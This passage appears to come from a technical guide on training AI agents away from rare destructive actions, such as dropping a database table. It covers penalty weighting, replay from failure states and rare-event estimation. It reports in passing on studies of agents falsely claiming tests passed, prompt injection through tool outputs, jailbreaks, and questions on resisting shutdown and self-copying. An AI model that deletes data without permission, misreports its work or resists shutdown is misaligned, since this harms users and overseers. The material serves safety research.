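Here p_ref is the probability that a frozen reference policy gives the same response, and β sets how sharply the loss reacts to the ratio. Differentiating gives the gradient of log p multiplied by

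2 × (p/p_ref)^β / (1 + (p/p_ref)^β)

The weight is exactly 1 when the current policy matches the reference, and it shrinks as the current policy makes the response less likely than the reference does. If the reference is the agent before training, the recorded drop starts with its full penalty. With β = 1 and the same learning rate, about 260 recorded drops lower the probability to 1e-8, and 100,000 lower it to about 2.5e-11. With β = 0.1, the weight shrinks more slowly, and it takes about 26 recorded drops to reach 1e-8.

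If the reference is the careless model, p/p_ref is 0.000002 before training begins, so NPO weights the drop as if the agent had already unlearned it. The weight is 0.000004 at β = 1. Lowering β to 0.1 raises it to 0.42, because the tenth root of 0.000002 is about 0.27. But as β approaches zero, NPO turns into plain minimization of log p, which has no lower limit, so a small β restores the penalty but weakens the limit on the loss.

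A trainer can also set NPO's p_ref to a constant. With p_ref = 1e-8 and β = 1, the weight is 1.98 at the start, 1 at the target and 0.18 at 1e-9, so NPO acts as a smooth version of the hinge. Like DRPO's threshold, a constant p_ref doesn't require probabilities from the source of the recording.

The unlearning experiments support the shape of NPO's loss. Zhang, Lin and colleagues trained models to forget some of 200 invented authors whose biographies they had memorized. Minimizing log-probability alone made the models' performance collapse, and they produced gibberish. The researchers attribute this to updates that stay the same size after the model has forgotten an example, and prove that NPO moves towards collapse exponentially more slowly. NPO combined with a loss on the data to keep was the first method to give reasonable results when forgetting half the authors. NPO is still in use,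 and *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) describes it as a stabilized form of minimizing log-probability. However, the memorized biographies began with high probabilities, so these experiments provide little evidence about making an already rare action rarer.

DPO also uses a preferred response, so it needs a pair, here an archive and a drop for the same state. Its weight is the logistic function of −β times the margin by which the policy favors the archive more than the reference does. If the reference is the starting policy, the margin is zero and the weight is 0.5. If the reference is the careless model and β = 1, the margin is 13.8 and the weight is about 0.000001.

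Published formulas scale the loss differently, which affects the choice of λ. Zhang, Lin and colleagues divide the DPO loss by β, while *A Gradient Analysis Framework for Rewarding Good and Penalizing Bad Examples* (2024) does not. At β = 0.1, the push is 0.20 with the division and 0.02 without it.

### Published mixtures and their weights

The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) groups off-policy methods for language models by three motives: using outside demonstrations, making training on stale data stable, and improving the theory. Suppressing a rare action isn't among them, and most published mixtures add good examples to on-policy training. Their choices about weights still apply to suppression, with some adjustments.

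*On-Policy RL Meets Off-Policy Experts* introduces CHORD, which adds supervised training on expert data as a term in GRPO's loss and changes the term's weight during training. The survey describes the effect as a smooth transition from imitation to on-policy exploration. *Selective Expert Guidance for Effective and Diverse Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also shrinks the weight over time. A shrinking weight makes sense for demonstrations, because the agent learns to produce the good behaviour itself and then gets rewards for it. It is a poor choice for recorded drops, because the agent's own samples never replace them and a penalty that fades to zero can't respond if their probability rises late in training.

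*Selective Expert Guidance* also keeps outside examples from distorting a group. It normalizes the agent's own runs among themselves and scores each outside run by how far its reward exceeds the average of the agent's runs. A recorded drop never exceeds that average, so its advantage would be zero. If the trainer also counted rewards below the average, the drop would get its full −10 and the agent's own advantages would not change.

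*Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces Critique-GRPO, which adds a second loss on corrected answers with the same weight as the on-policy loss. When all of a model's attempts at a problem fail, the method shows the model a critique and trains on its revisions. It subtracts the same average from the rewards of both sets of answers and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. After training on 4,000 problems, Qwen3-8B scored on average about 4.5 percentage points higher with Critique-GRPO than with GRPO across eight reasoning benchmarks.

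Without the division, the penalty keeps its size, and so does the gap between the agent's successes and failures. But if the trainer raises the penalty to −10,000, the shared average gives every on-policy run an unearned +1,250, so a separate average is safer for large penalties.

*MOER* (2026) uses different loss formulas for on-policy and off-policy tokens and weights the off-policy loss by a single fixed coefficient, α. The on-policy loss is GRPO with clipping but without division by the standard deviation. The paper attributes LUFFY's instability late in training to not clipping on-policy tokens. This explanation supports keeping the clip on the on-policy loss when outside data is added.

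#### A negative term with a hidden floor

*Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* covers a case closer to the recorded drop, because its negative term trains on verified failures that another model produced. The term minimizes the log-probability of each failed response, weighted by λ and by an importance ratio for the whole sequence. The exact ratio for the drop is 0.000002, so this weight would seem to remove nearly all of the drop's effect on training.

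The paper's stabilizing rule limits the logarithm of each token's ratio to between −0.08 and 0.3 before summing the logarithms. The three decisive tokens each have a log-ratio of −4.4, which the rule raises to −0.08, so their sum is −0.24 and the weight on the call becomes 0.79. A second limit keeps any sequence's weight above about 0.000045.

The penalty therefore never falls below a minimum. The decisive tokens have already reached their limit, so their contribution to the weight doesn't fall as the deletion becomes rarer, and the penalty continues until training ends. All 30 tokens also get the same weight, so the agent learns to avoid the database tool as well as the deletion.

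The experiment used 50,000 correct and 50,000 failed solutions to logic puzzles, all written by Qwen3-8B. Adding the failures gave higher accuracy after later reinforcement learning than using the same method on correct solutions alone. Some of the trained models were smaller than Qwen3-8B, so their negatives came from a different policy. But the negative term was used only in the supervised stage, before reinforcement learning. Nothing would then keep the drop's probability low during reinforcement learning, because the samples from that stage don't contain it.

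The paper also reports results for CHORD on the puzzles with a 0.6-billion-parameter base model. CHORD solved 11.4% at the first attempt, against 10.0% for ordinary supervised training and 12.5% for the paper's own method. With eight attempts, CHORD solved 31.3%, against 40.0% for supervised training. CHORD's designers didn't intend it for untrained base models, so this is a hard test for it.

#### Recorded pairs without on-policy training

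Loye and colleagues compared DPO on recorded pairs with on-policy training but didn't test the two together. The collapses described earlier happened on the two models that hadn't generated the pairs. Training stayed stable on Qwen3-8B, which had generated them, but DPO lowered its average risk score only to 37.6%, against 15.9% for on-policy training with the same rubric. DPO also cut its function-calling score from 83.7 to 60.7, against 79.5 for on-policy training.

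### Restarting from the dangerous situation

A trainer can replay a recording up to the situation where the recorded action happened and let the current policy continue from there, instead of penalizing that action. The current policy samples every new action, so each ratio starts at 1 and ordinary on-policy training applies. The replay changes only the mix of situations, which is a legitimate correction, as earlier examples showed.

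The agent drops the table 1% of the time after a failed migration, so a group of eight runs from that state has about an 8% chance of containing a drop. From an ordinary state, where the probability is 1e-6 per run, the chance for a group of eight is one in 125,000.

The replayed tokens themselves should usually get no gradient. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) replays parts of solutions that the model would hardly ever write, and always masks the gradient on them to avoid the instability of training on very off-policy tokens. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) adds that, without the mask, the replayed tokens would inherit the advantage of whatever the agent does next.

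An unmasked loss on a dangerous prefix would reward the wrong step. Suppose the prefix ends just after the careless model schedules a drop, and the agent then cancels it. If the trainer groups this run with others that fail, the run gets a positive advantage, and the unmasked loss would make scheduling the drop more likely as well as cancelling it.

A trainer may want to include a replayed prefix in the loss when the prefix is good. *From Trajectories to Prefixes* (2026) replayed the opening moves of a stronger model in simulated household tasks. Training on those moves as well as the agent's own, instead of using them only as context, raised average success from 52.6% to 70.3%.

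#### What the agent can learn from the middle of a recording

Replay works well when harm is delayed. In the earlier four-step recording, the table disappeared two steps after the agent scheduled the drop, so an agent that starts after the scheduling step can still cancel it, and training can reward it for doing so. Some runs must cancel for this to work, because if all eight carry on and lose the table, they earn the same reward and GRPO gets no signal.

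Replay can even help within a single tool call. If the replayed recording includes the first two of the three decisive tokens, the agent writes the third with a probability of 1%. Lowering that to 0.1% takes about 450 average updates at the earlier learning rate, compared with 4.5 million for the correctly weighted recordings, and makes the full deletion ten times rarer, from 1e-6 to 1e-7. However, the agent learns only to abandon a deletion it has partly written, and the first two tokens remain as likely as before. Replaying part of the decision is also impossible when a single token carries all of it.

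Training can be unstable even when the ratio is 1. *MOER* reports instability when a model gets ordinary on-policy training on the tokens it writes after an expert's prefix, because the prefix shifts its output away from its usual distribution. *MOER* moves those tokens to the off-policy loss, which gives them smoother weights.

### Training from the agent's own failures

In *MOER* and *Reuse your FLOPs*, the prefixes come from outside the model. Other methods collect the agent's own mistakes and restart from them, which keeps the starting states closer to those the agent will encounter.

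#### Failure prefixes in mathematics

Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, studied problems that a model solves almost every time, so that many groups give GRPO no signal. They sampled 128 solutions from a 1.5-billion-parameter model for each of about 7,500 problems. For problems with one to seven failures, they cut off a failed solution at a point from which the model would still recover about half the time. A group of eight runs continued from that point nearly always contains both successes and failures.

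Training from these prefixes raised average accuracy on five competition benchmarks from 40.6% to 44.5%, while training on the same problems from the beginning reached only 40.7%. The model trained from prefixes recovered better from wrong steps but benefited slightly less from correct ones, which suggests it had become quicker to abandon a line of reasoning. A database agent trained mainly on dangerous states might similarly back out of deletions that the user wants.

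#### Self-ReSET

*Self-ReSET* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to harmful requests. A separate guard model checks the reasoning as the model writes it and marks the first point where it turns unsafe. The trainer cuts the text there and stores the prefix in a buffer that discards its oldest entries when full. Later training starts from these prefixes and rewards a safe final answer. Training also includes harmless requests, for which the model earns a reward only if it doesn't refuse.

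The training set had 3,000 prompts, half of them harmful. The table shows how often Qwen3-8B responded safely to two sets of adversarial prompts. DAPO is the variant of GRPO that Self-ReSET builds on, and RECAP is an earlier method that starts from unsafe text written in advance.

| Training | WildJailbreak | Fortress |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.0% | 48.9% |
| DAPO from the prompt | 82.8% | 62.7% |
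| RECAP | 80.2% | 62.5% |
| Self-ReSET | 95.1% | 77.2% |

Self-ReSET preserved mathematics scores and lowered compliance with harmless requests only from 98.8% to 96.4%. The comparison with RECAP suggests that a model may learn less from unsafe states produced elsewhere, such as those in red-team recordings, than from its own. Self-ReSET's advantage varied, and on a Llama-based model it scored 94.6% on WildJailbreak against RECAP's 93.0%.

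#### Repairing failed tool use

*On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment* (Yin, Li and Wang, May 2026) extended failure-based training to agents that use tools. Its method, FATE, puts a failed run and an automatic checker's verdict into the prompt, and the same model proposes up to eight corrected runs that start the task over instead of continuing the failed run. The checker executes each corrected run and discards any that are unsafe or invalid, or that refuse a legitimate task. The model first trains on the remaining runs as demonstrations. It then samples new corrected runs, and a clipped on-policy objective rewards the better ones.

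The tests used AgentDojo, where attackers plant text in tool outputs to hijack the agent, and AgentHarm, which consists of harmful requests. After two rounds, the attack success rate for Qwen3-8B on new AgentDojo tasks fell from 81.2% to 54.0%, and completion of the user's task rose from 13.2% to 39.2%. Compliance on AgentHarm fell from 71.9% to 12.5%. When the repairs weren't re-checked, the attack success rate was 62.1%, so the model's own corrections aren't reliable labels without checking.

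These failures were common before training. If a trainer gave FATE the careless model's drop to repair, the agent would propose an archive nearly every time. Training on those archives as demonstrations would produce the cross-entropy push of 0.000001, and the eight scores in the on-policy stage would be equal.

#### Rebuilding the state of a terminal agent

In *MiRL*, Tian, Khan and colleagues (2026) give the most direct evidence on agents that run commands. They ran a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model in 2,017 simulated command-line environments, and a second model flagged 12,746 wrong steps. Eight kinds of mistake, including false claims that tests had passed, accounted for 52.1% of them. Training then restarted the agent just before such a mistake. A run earned a reward only if it passed the task's tests and a judge saw no repeat of the mistake in the next five steps.

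On new starting points, the agent repeated the measured mistakes 43% to 57% less often on average, depending on the judge. False claims about tests fell from 26.7% to 8.1% according to the judge used in training, and from 29.8% to 11.7% according to another judge. Starting from the mistakes added 7.9 points to the score on one benchmark, and the judge's condition added another 6.5. The researchers trained only one model, once with each method, so the exact gains are uncertain.

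The rate of the least common of the four measured mistakes, printing a binary file as text, stayed at about 5%. When an agent was trained only to pass tests, from the start of each task, the rate rose from 4.1% to 21.9%. On-policy training can therefore make an uncommon mistake more common when the reward ignores it, and restarting just before the mistake doesn't always reduce it.

Rebuilding the dangerous state was also difficult. Tian and colleagues reran the recorded commands in a fresh container and kept a starting point only if every output matched the recording exactly. Only 219 of 640 (34%) passed. Commands whose output depends on the time, randomness or a network connection often failed. A recording of a deletion in a live company database would probably fail too, unless the trainer built a copy of the database and its surrounding services.

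### Actions that replay cannot reach

Replay needs a state from which the current policy sometimes takes the harmful action. Kim and colleagues couldn't use 2,455 of their problems because 128 attempts at each had produced no failure. A problem with a failure rate of one in a million would almost certainly have been excluded too. Replaying a red team's recording has the same limitation. If the agent, restarted in the exact state where the careless model dropped the table, would still archive 999,999 times in a million, then the restarts will almost never produce a drop.

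Replaying more of the recording doesn't always help. If the replay includes the table's deletion, the agent can learn to report the loss or restore a backup, but not to avoid the deletion. Masking the replayed steps also means that the ones leading into danger get no penalty. An agent might become good at cancelling scheduled drops while still using administrator tokens it finds in unrelated files.

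When the current policy is very unlikely to repeat a recorded bad action, such as a deletion, only a loss on that action itself supplies a gradient. A trainer can find these cases by replaying each recording up to the decision and sampling the current policy a few hundred times. If the agent sometimes repeats the action, on-policy training from that state can use the full reward without an importance ratio. If it never does, a hinge loss on the decisive tokens can lower the action's probability further, but the trainer then needs another way to measure that probability, because it is too small to show up in the samples.

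## Checking whether the penalty changed the policy

If the agent almost never deleted anything before the penalty, running it and counting deletions can't show whether the penalty worked. An action with probability p stays absent from n runs with probability (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when n reaches about 3/p. So n runs without a deletion show, with 95% confidence, only that p is below about 3/n. For example, a thousand clean runs are compatible with a deletion rate as high as 0.3%. Confirming a rate below 1e-6 takes the three million clean runs calculated earlier, and confirming one below 1e-8 takes 300 million.

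Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, point out that a count of zero is not enough to tell a probability of 1e-10 from one of 1e-20. Measuring a rate takes more runs than bounding it. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, calculate that an event with a probability of 1e-9 needs about 10^11 runs for a standard error of 10%.

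Sampling can still detect a penalty that has backfired. If training has raised the drop rate to 1%, 300 runs have a 95% chance of including at least one drop. But the trainer needs many samples per situation. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on 313 harmful requests. When the models gave only their most likely answers, each answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. After 10,000 samples per request, Llama had given at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them and Qwen to 63.9%.

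### Scoring the recorded action

To measure how training changed the probability of a recorded action, a trainer can feed the recording up to the decision into the checkpoints from before and after training, and add up each checkpoint's log-probabilities for the decisive tokens. In the 30-token call, each of the three decisive tokens starts with a log-probability of −4.6, for a total of −13.8. A penalty that reaches the 1e-8 target lowers the total to −18.4. The check takes one pass through each checkpoint and has no sampling noise.

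The decisive tokens need to be scored separately from the whole call. In the earlier example of GRPO's clipping, the agent's use of the database tool fell from 50% to 27%. The log-probability of the whole call would fall by 0.62, which looks like progress even though the decisive tokens are as likely as before.

The score is also weak evidence when the loss contains it. A hinge loss directly lowers the score, so reaching the target shows that optimization succeeded on the recorded tokens, but not that the table is safer.

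Many differently worded calls do the same harm. Jones and colleagues ran into this problem when they measured how readily models give dangerous chemical instructions. Most of their experiments scored one fixed sentence, which takes little compute but misses the same instruction with its ingredients in another order. In a smaller experiment, they sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries and counted those that contained a telltale keyword.

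A database agent can destroy a table by dropping it, dropping the schema that contains it, running a script or erasing the data files. Suppose the recorded wording of the command has a probability of 1e-6 and all the other methods together have another 1e-6. Lowering the recorded wording to 1e-8 cuts its probability a hundredfold, but the chance of losing the table falls only from 2e-6 to 1.01e-6.

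### Estimating the total probability of harm

The tiny importance ratios that silence recorded drops in training also make it possible to estimate the current policy's drop rate from few samples. Suppose we record 1,000 decisions from the careless model, and about 500 are drops. Each drop has a ratio of 0.000002, so summing the drops' ratios and dividing by 1,000 gives a drop rate of about 1e-6 for the current policy, with a standard error of about 3% of that estimate. Sampling the current policy directly would take a billion runs to match this precision.

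The estimate covers only the methods that appear in the recordings. Suppose the careless model deletes the data files once in 100,000 decisions, and the current policy does so once in a million. A batch of 1,000 recordings has about a 1% chance of containing such a case. If it contains none, the estimate leaves out the deletions and is 1e-6, when the true total is 2e-6. A single case raises the estimate to about 1e-4, because its ratio of 0.1 is averaged over only 1,000 recordings.

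The penalty makes this error worse. After training cuts the ordinary drop to 1e-8, nearly all the remaining risk comes from deleting the files, and 99% of batches would give an estimate of 1e-8 for the total risk, a hundred times too low. Yang and colleagues call this under-coverage and warn that the effective sample size may not reveal it. If the careless model never deletes the files, more recordings won't help. In *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents*, Li, Bi and Ding (2026) make the same point about operational logs and add targeted trials where the logs have poor coverage. They tested this on two simulated environments and driving data, but their aim was to estimate average performance, not rare failures.

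#### Wu and Hilton's benchmark

Wu and Hilton studied a simplified version of the problem. They drew random inputs for transformers with one, two and four layers and estimated how often a given token would be the model's most likely next token. They chose tokens for which the true probability of this was between 1e-9 and 1e-5, as measured with 4.3 billion samples, and limited each estimation method to 65,536 model calls.

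Importance sampling searches for inputs that produce the target, samples more of them, and corrects for the oversampling with the importance ratio. Activation extrapolation doesn't need to find such inputs. Its best version records the model's internal activations on ordinary inputs, splits each into two uncorrelated parts, and recombines the parts as if they were independent, so that n recordings yield n² artificial ones. Importance sampling was more accurate, and both beat direct sampling.

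*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) gives reason to doubt that ranking. Wu and Hilton had adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a trainer wouldn't have. Without the adjustment, importance sampling often returned exactly zero for the rarest targets. A trainer could easily mistake that zero for evidence that the penalty had worked.

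Activation extrapolation avoided estimates of zero but overestimated probabilities, especially for the rarest targets. Parulekar and Liu's method splits a rare event into a chain of more common ones, much as a probability of 1e-6 can be split into six successive steps of 10%. It was less biased but varied more from target to target. It generally did better when underestimates and overestimates were about equally bad, while activation extrapolation did better when underestimates were much worse, which is closer to the situation with a database deletion.

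#### Successors that estimate whole outputs

Angell and colleagues estimate the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to a fixed request, however the answer is worded. They make an unsafe copy of the model by shifting its internal activations, sample answers from the copy, and use the importance ratio to correct for the difference between the two models. A separate model judges whether each answer is harmful. They needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling, and could estimate probabilities around 1e-4 from 500 answers.

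They also found that one wording of a request is a poor guide to other wordings. They had another model reword each request 25 times without adversarial tricks. For one request about demeaning someone because of their gender, the estimated chance that the model Phi-4 would answer harmfully rose from 5e-12 to 1.5e-3 under the worst rewording. Direct sampling can't verify the lower figure, but rewordings moved many estimates by several orders of magnitude. A trainer should therefore measure the drop under reworded requests as well as the recorded one.

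Yang and colleagues intend their method for agents, and give the deletion of a production database as an example, but they tested it on text generation. The method trains a copy of the model to produce the event more often, with a penalty that keeps the copy close to the original. The copy can be trained to take a necessary step, such as issuing any delete command, as long as this training signal doesn't miss important routes to the event. For one family of events with probabilities between 1e-9 and 1e-7, the method was on average over 800 times more efficient than direct sampling, even counting the training of the copy. On GPT-2, with 128 samples per estimate, 95% of estimates for events rarer than 1e-7 were within about 1.2 orders of magnitude of the truth. That is precise enough to detect a fall from 1e-6 to 1e-9, but not a halving.

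They also tested the approach of *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026), which repeatedly alters parts of sampled texts to move them towards the event. This approach found no instances of events rarer than about 1e-5.

Yang and colleagues estimated their reference values for how often a token appears by running the model normally and adding up the token's probability at each step until it appeared. Every run then contributes a small positive number instead of zero. A trainer can do the same for a destructive command that depends on one token. It works less well for a three-token command, because the agent has to write the first two tokens before the third has a meaningful probability.

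*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that generates many answers in parallel from the original model, without using an unsafe copy. The method pauses at intervals to group the partial answers by the model's internal activations. It then duplicates answers in thinly populated groups, discards some in crowded ones, and adjusts the weights so that each group keeps its total probability. The estimate is unbiased no matter how the answers are grouped.

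In a test with a small story-writing model, the method's best settings gave an average estimate of 1.29e-5 for an event with a probability of 1.24e-5. However, individual runs varied by more than the value itself, and the method was only about twice as efficient as direct sampling. Its main advantage is that old samples can be reused when the definition of harm widens. Liu and colleagues reused them to estimate a broader event with a probability of 2.89e-4 and got 2.85e-4, while two methods that sample from a modified model gave 1.1e-4 and 1.2e-4. A trainer who discovers a new way of deleting a table could reuse the earlier runs in the same way.

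None of these papers compared a model before and after training with a penalty.

### Forecasting from tests to deployment

Jones and colleagues forecast the worst case in a large deployment from a much smaller test. They measure each test query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model responds to it with the unwanted behaviour. They then plot the ten most dangerous queries, using the logarithms of the number of queries and of the surprisal as the axes, fit a straight line through them, and extend it.

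Suppose a trainer computes the policy's probability of the drop in 1,000 situations. The highest probability is 1e-4 among 100 of them and 1e-3 among all 1,000. The corresponding surprisals are 9.2 and 6.9, so checking ten times as many situations lowers the minimum surprisal by a quarter in this example.

| Number of situations | Surprisal in the worst one | Probability of drop there |
|---|---|---|
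| 100 | 9.2 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 5.2 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 | 3.9 | 2.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.9 | 5.4% |

Only the first two rows come from measurements. Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts for dangerous chemical and biological instructions were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all their test sizes, 72% of forecasts were that close, and the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time. A simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores underestimated it 72% of the time.

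They also tested the method on multiple-choice questions about seeking power, resisting shutdown and copying oneself elsewhere, using 100,000 different instructions to set the model's role. These forecasts were closer, but multiple-choice answers may not match an agent's actions. No forecast extended more than three orders of magnitude beyond the test, and all assumed that deployment would bring the same kinds of queries as the test.

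To check a penalty, the trainer should repeat the forecast on situations outside the training data. If results improve in the recorded situations but the forecast for the new ones doesn't, the agent has learned to avoid the drop only where it was punished.

### A diagnostic log for one batch

These estimates show whether the penalty worked, but to find out why it failed, a trainer needs a log with one row for each recorded negative. The example batch below has seven drops from different situations, and each gets one of the treatments described earlier so that a single table can show every fault. The learning rate is 0.1, the target probability is 1e-8 (a surprisal of 18.4), and a negative push lowers the drop logit.

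| Drop | Surprisal before | Final weight | Clipped or masked | Push on drop logit | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 13.8 | 0 | clipped | 0 | 0 |
| B | 13.8 | 0.000002 | no | −0.00002 | −0.000004 |
| C | 13.8 | 1 | no | −10 | −2.0 |
| D | 20.7 | 0.1 | no | −1 | −0.2 |
| E | 230 | 1 | no | −10 | −2.0 |
| F | 13.8 | 1 | no | +0.1 | +0.02 |
| G | 13.8 | 0 | masked | 0 | +0.3 |

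The penalty is working in C and D. C is still a hundred times more likely than the target, so it gets the full penalty. D has fallen below the target, so a taper has reduced its weight.

PPO's clipping removed the penalty from A, and the correct importance weight shrank B's penalty to nearly zero. Checking only the clipping column would miss B, as would checking for exact zeros.

E is a runaway, because the push is still at full strength at a probability of 1e-100. In a single row, only the surprisal distinguishes it from C, which is healthy. An alarm should therefore go off when the surprisal is well past the target and the push hasn't faded.

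F has the wrong sign because the baseline was lowered in a group that contained only drops. The change is small, but it would repeat in every such batch.

G has no gradient of its own, but updates from other examples raised its log-probability by 0.3. Only the last column shows this change. The trainer has to compute that column by scoring the drop again after the optimizer step, so it also includes the effect of any rescaling by Adam.

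The average change across the seven drops is −0.55, which looks like steady progress even though only C and D behave as intended. The log therefore has to keep the rows separate, with separate entries for the decisive and the shared tokens of a tool call. Two more quantities that Li defines are worth adding for the negatives alone:

- The perplexity ratio, which is the inverse of the geometric mean ratio, is 1.5 for the whole 30-token call and 79 for its three decisive tokens.
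- The chi-squared estimate falls to almost −1 when every negative has a weight near zero, although a true chi-squared divergence can't be negative.

### Side effects, and an action or only a phrasing

A penalty can have its intended effect and still damage the agent. The unweighted runs in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* ended with mostly uncheckable answers, so a trainer should count tool calls that don't parse. If 3,000 calls all parse, the failure rate is probably below about 0.1%. Measuring task success takes a larger sample than people often use. With 1,000 tasks before training and 1,000 after, and a success rate near 70%, a fall of less than about four percentage points is hard to distinguish from noise.

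Safe calls that resemble the harmful one need a separate test, because they share the most tokens with it. The agent should still drop a temporary table that it created, or a table that the user has explicitly asked it to drop. It makes these calls often enough in those situations that a few hundred samples can reveal a large drop in their frequency.

Explicitly authorized drops also help show what the agent has learned. The trainer scores the recorded wording with and without permission, and other destructive wordings without permission.

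| What training suppressed | Recorded wording, no permission | Other wordings, no permission | Recorded wording, with permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the phrasing | falls | unchanged | falls |
| Unauthorized deletion | falls | falls | unchanged |
| Deletion in general | falls | falls | falls |

The other wordings should come from a disposable copy of the database. A careless model can try to destroy the table there in as many ways as possible, and the trainer keeps the attempts that succeed. The trainer should then hold out whole methods for the test, not just individual texts. If training includes SQL commands and the test includes only file deletions, a fall in the test scores can't come from memorized phrases.

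A second test checks the outcome instead of the text. The trainer restarts the agent after the failed migration, where it used to drop the table 1% of the time, and checks after each run whether the table still exists, so any method of deletion counts. Three thousand clean runs would show that the rate has fallen below 0.1%, and running that many is practical because the starting rate is high. In states where the starting rate is one in a million, the trainer has to rely on scores and importance-sampling estimates, which can miss methods that nobody has thought of.
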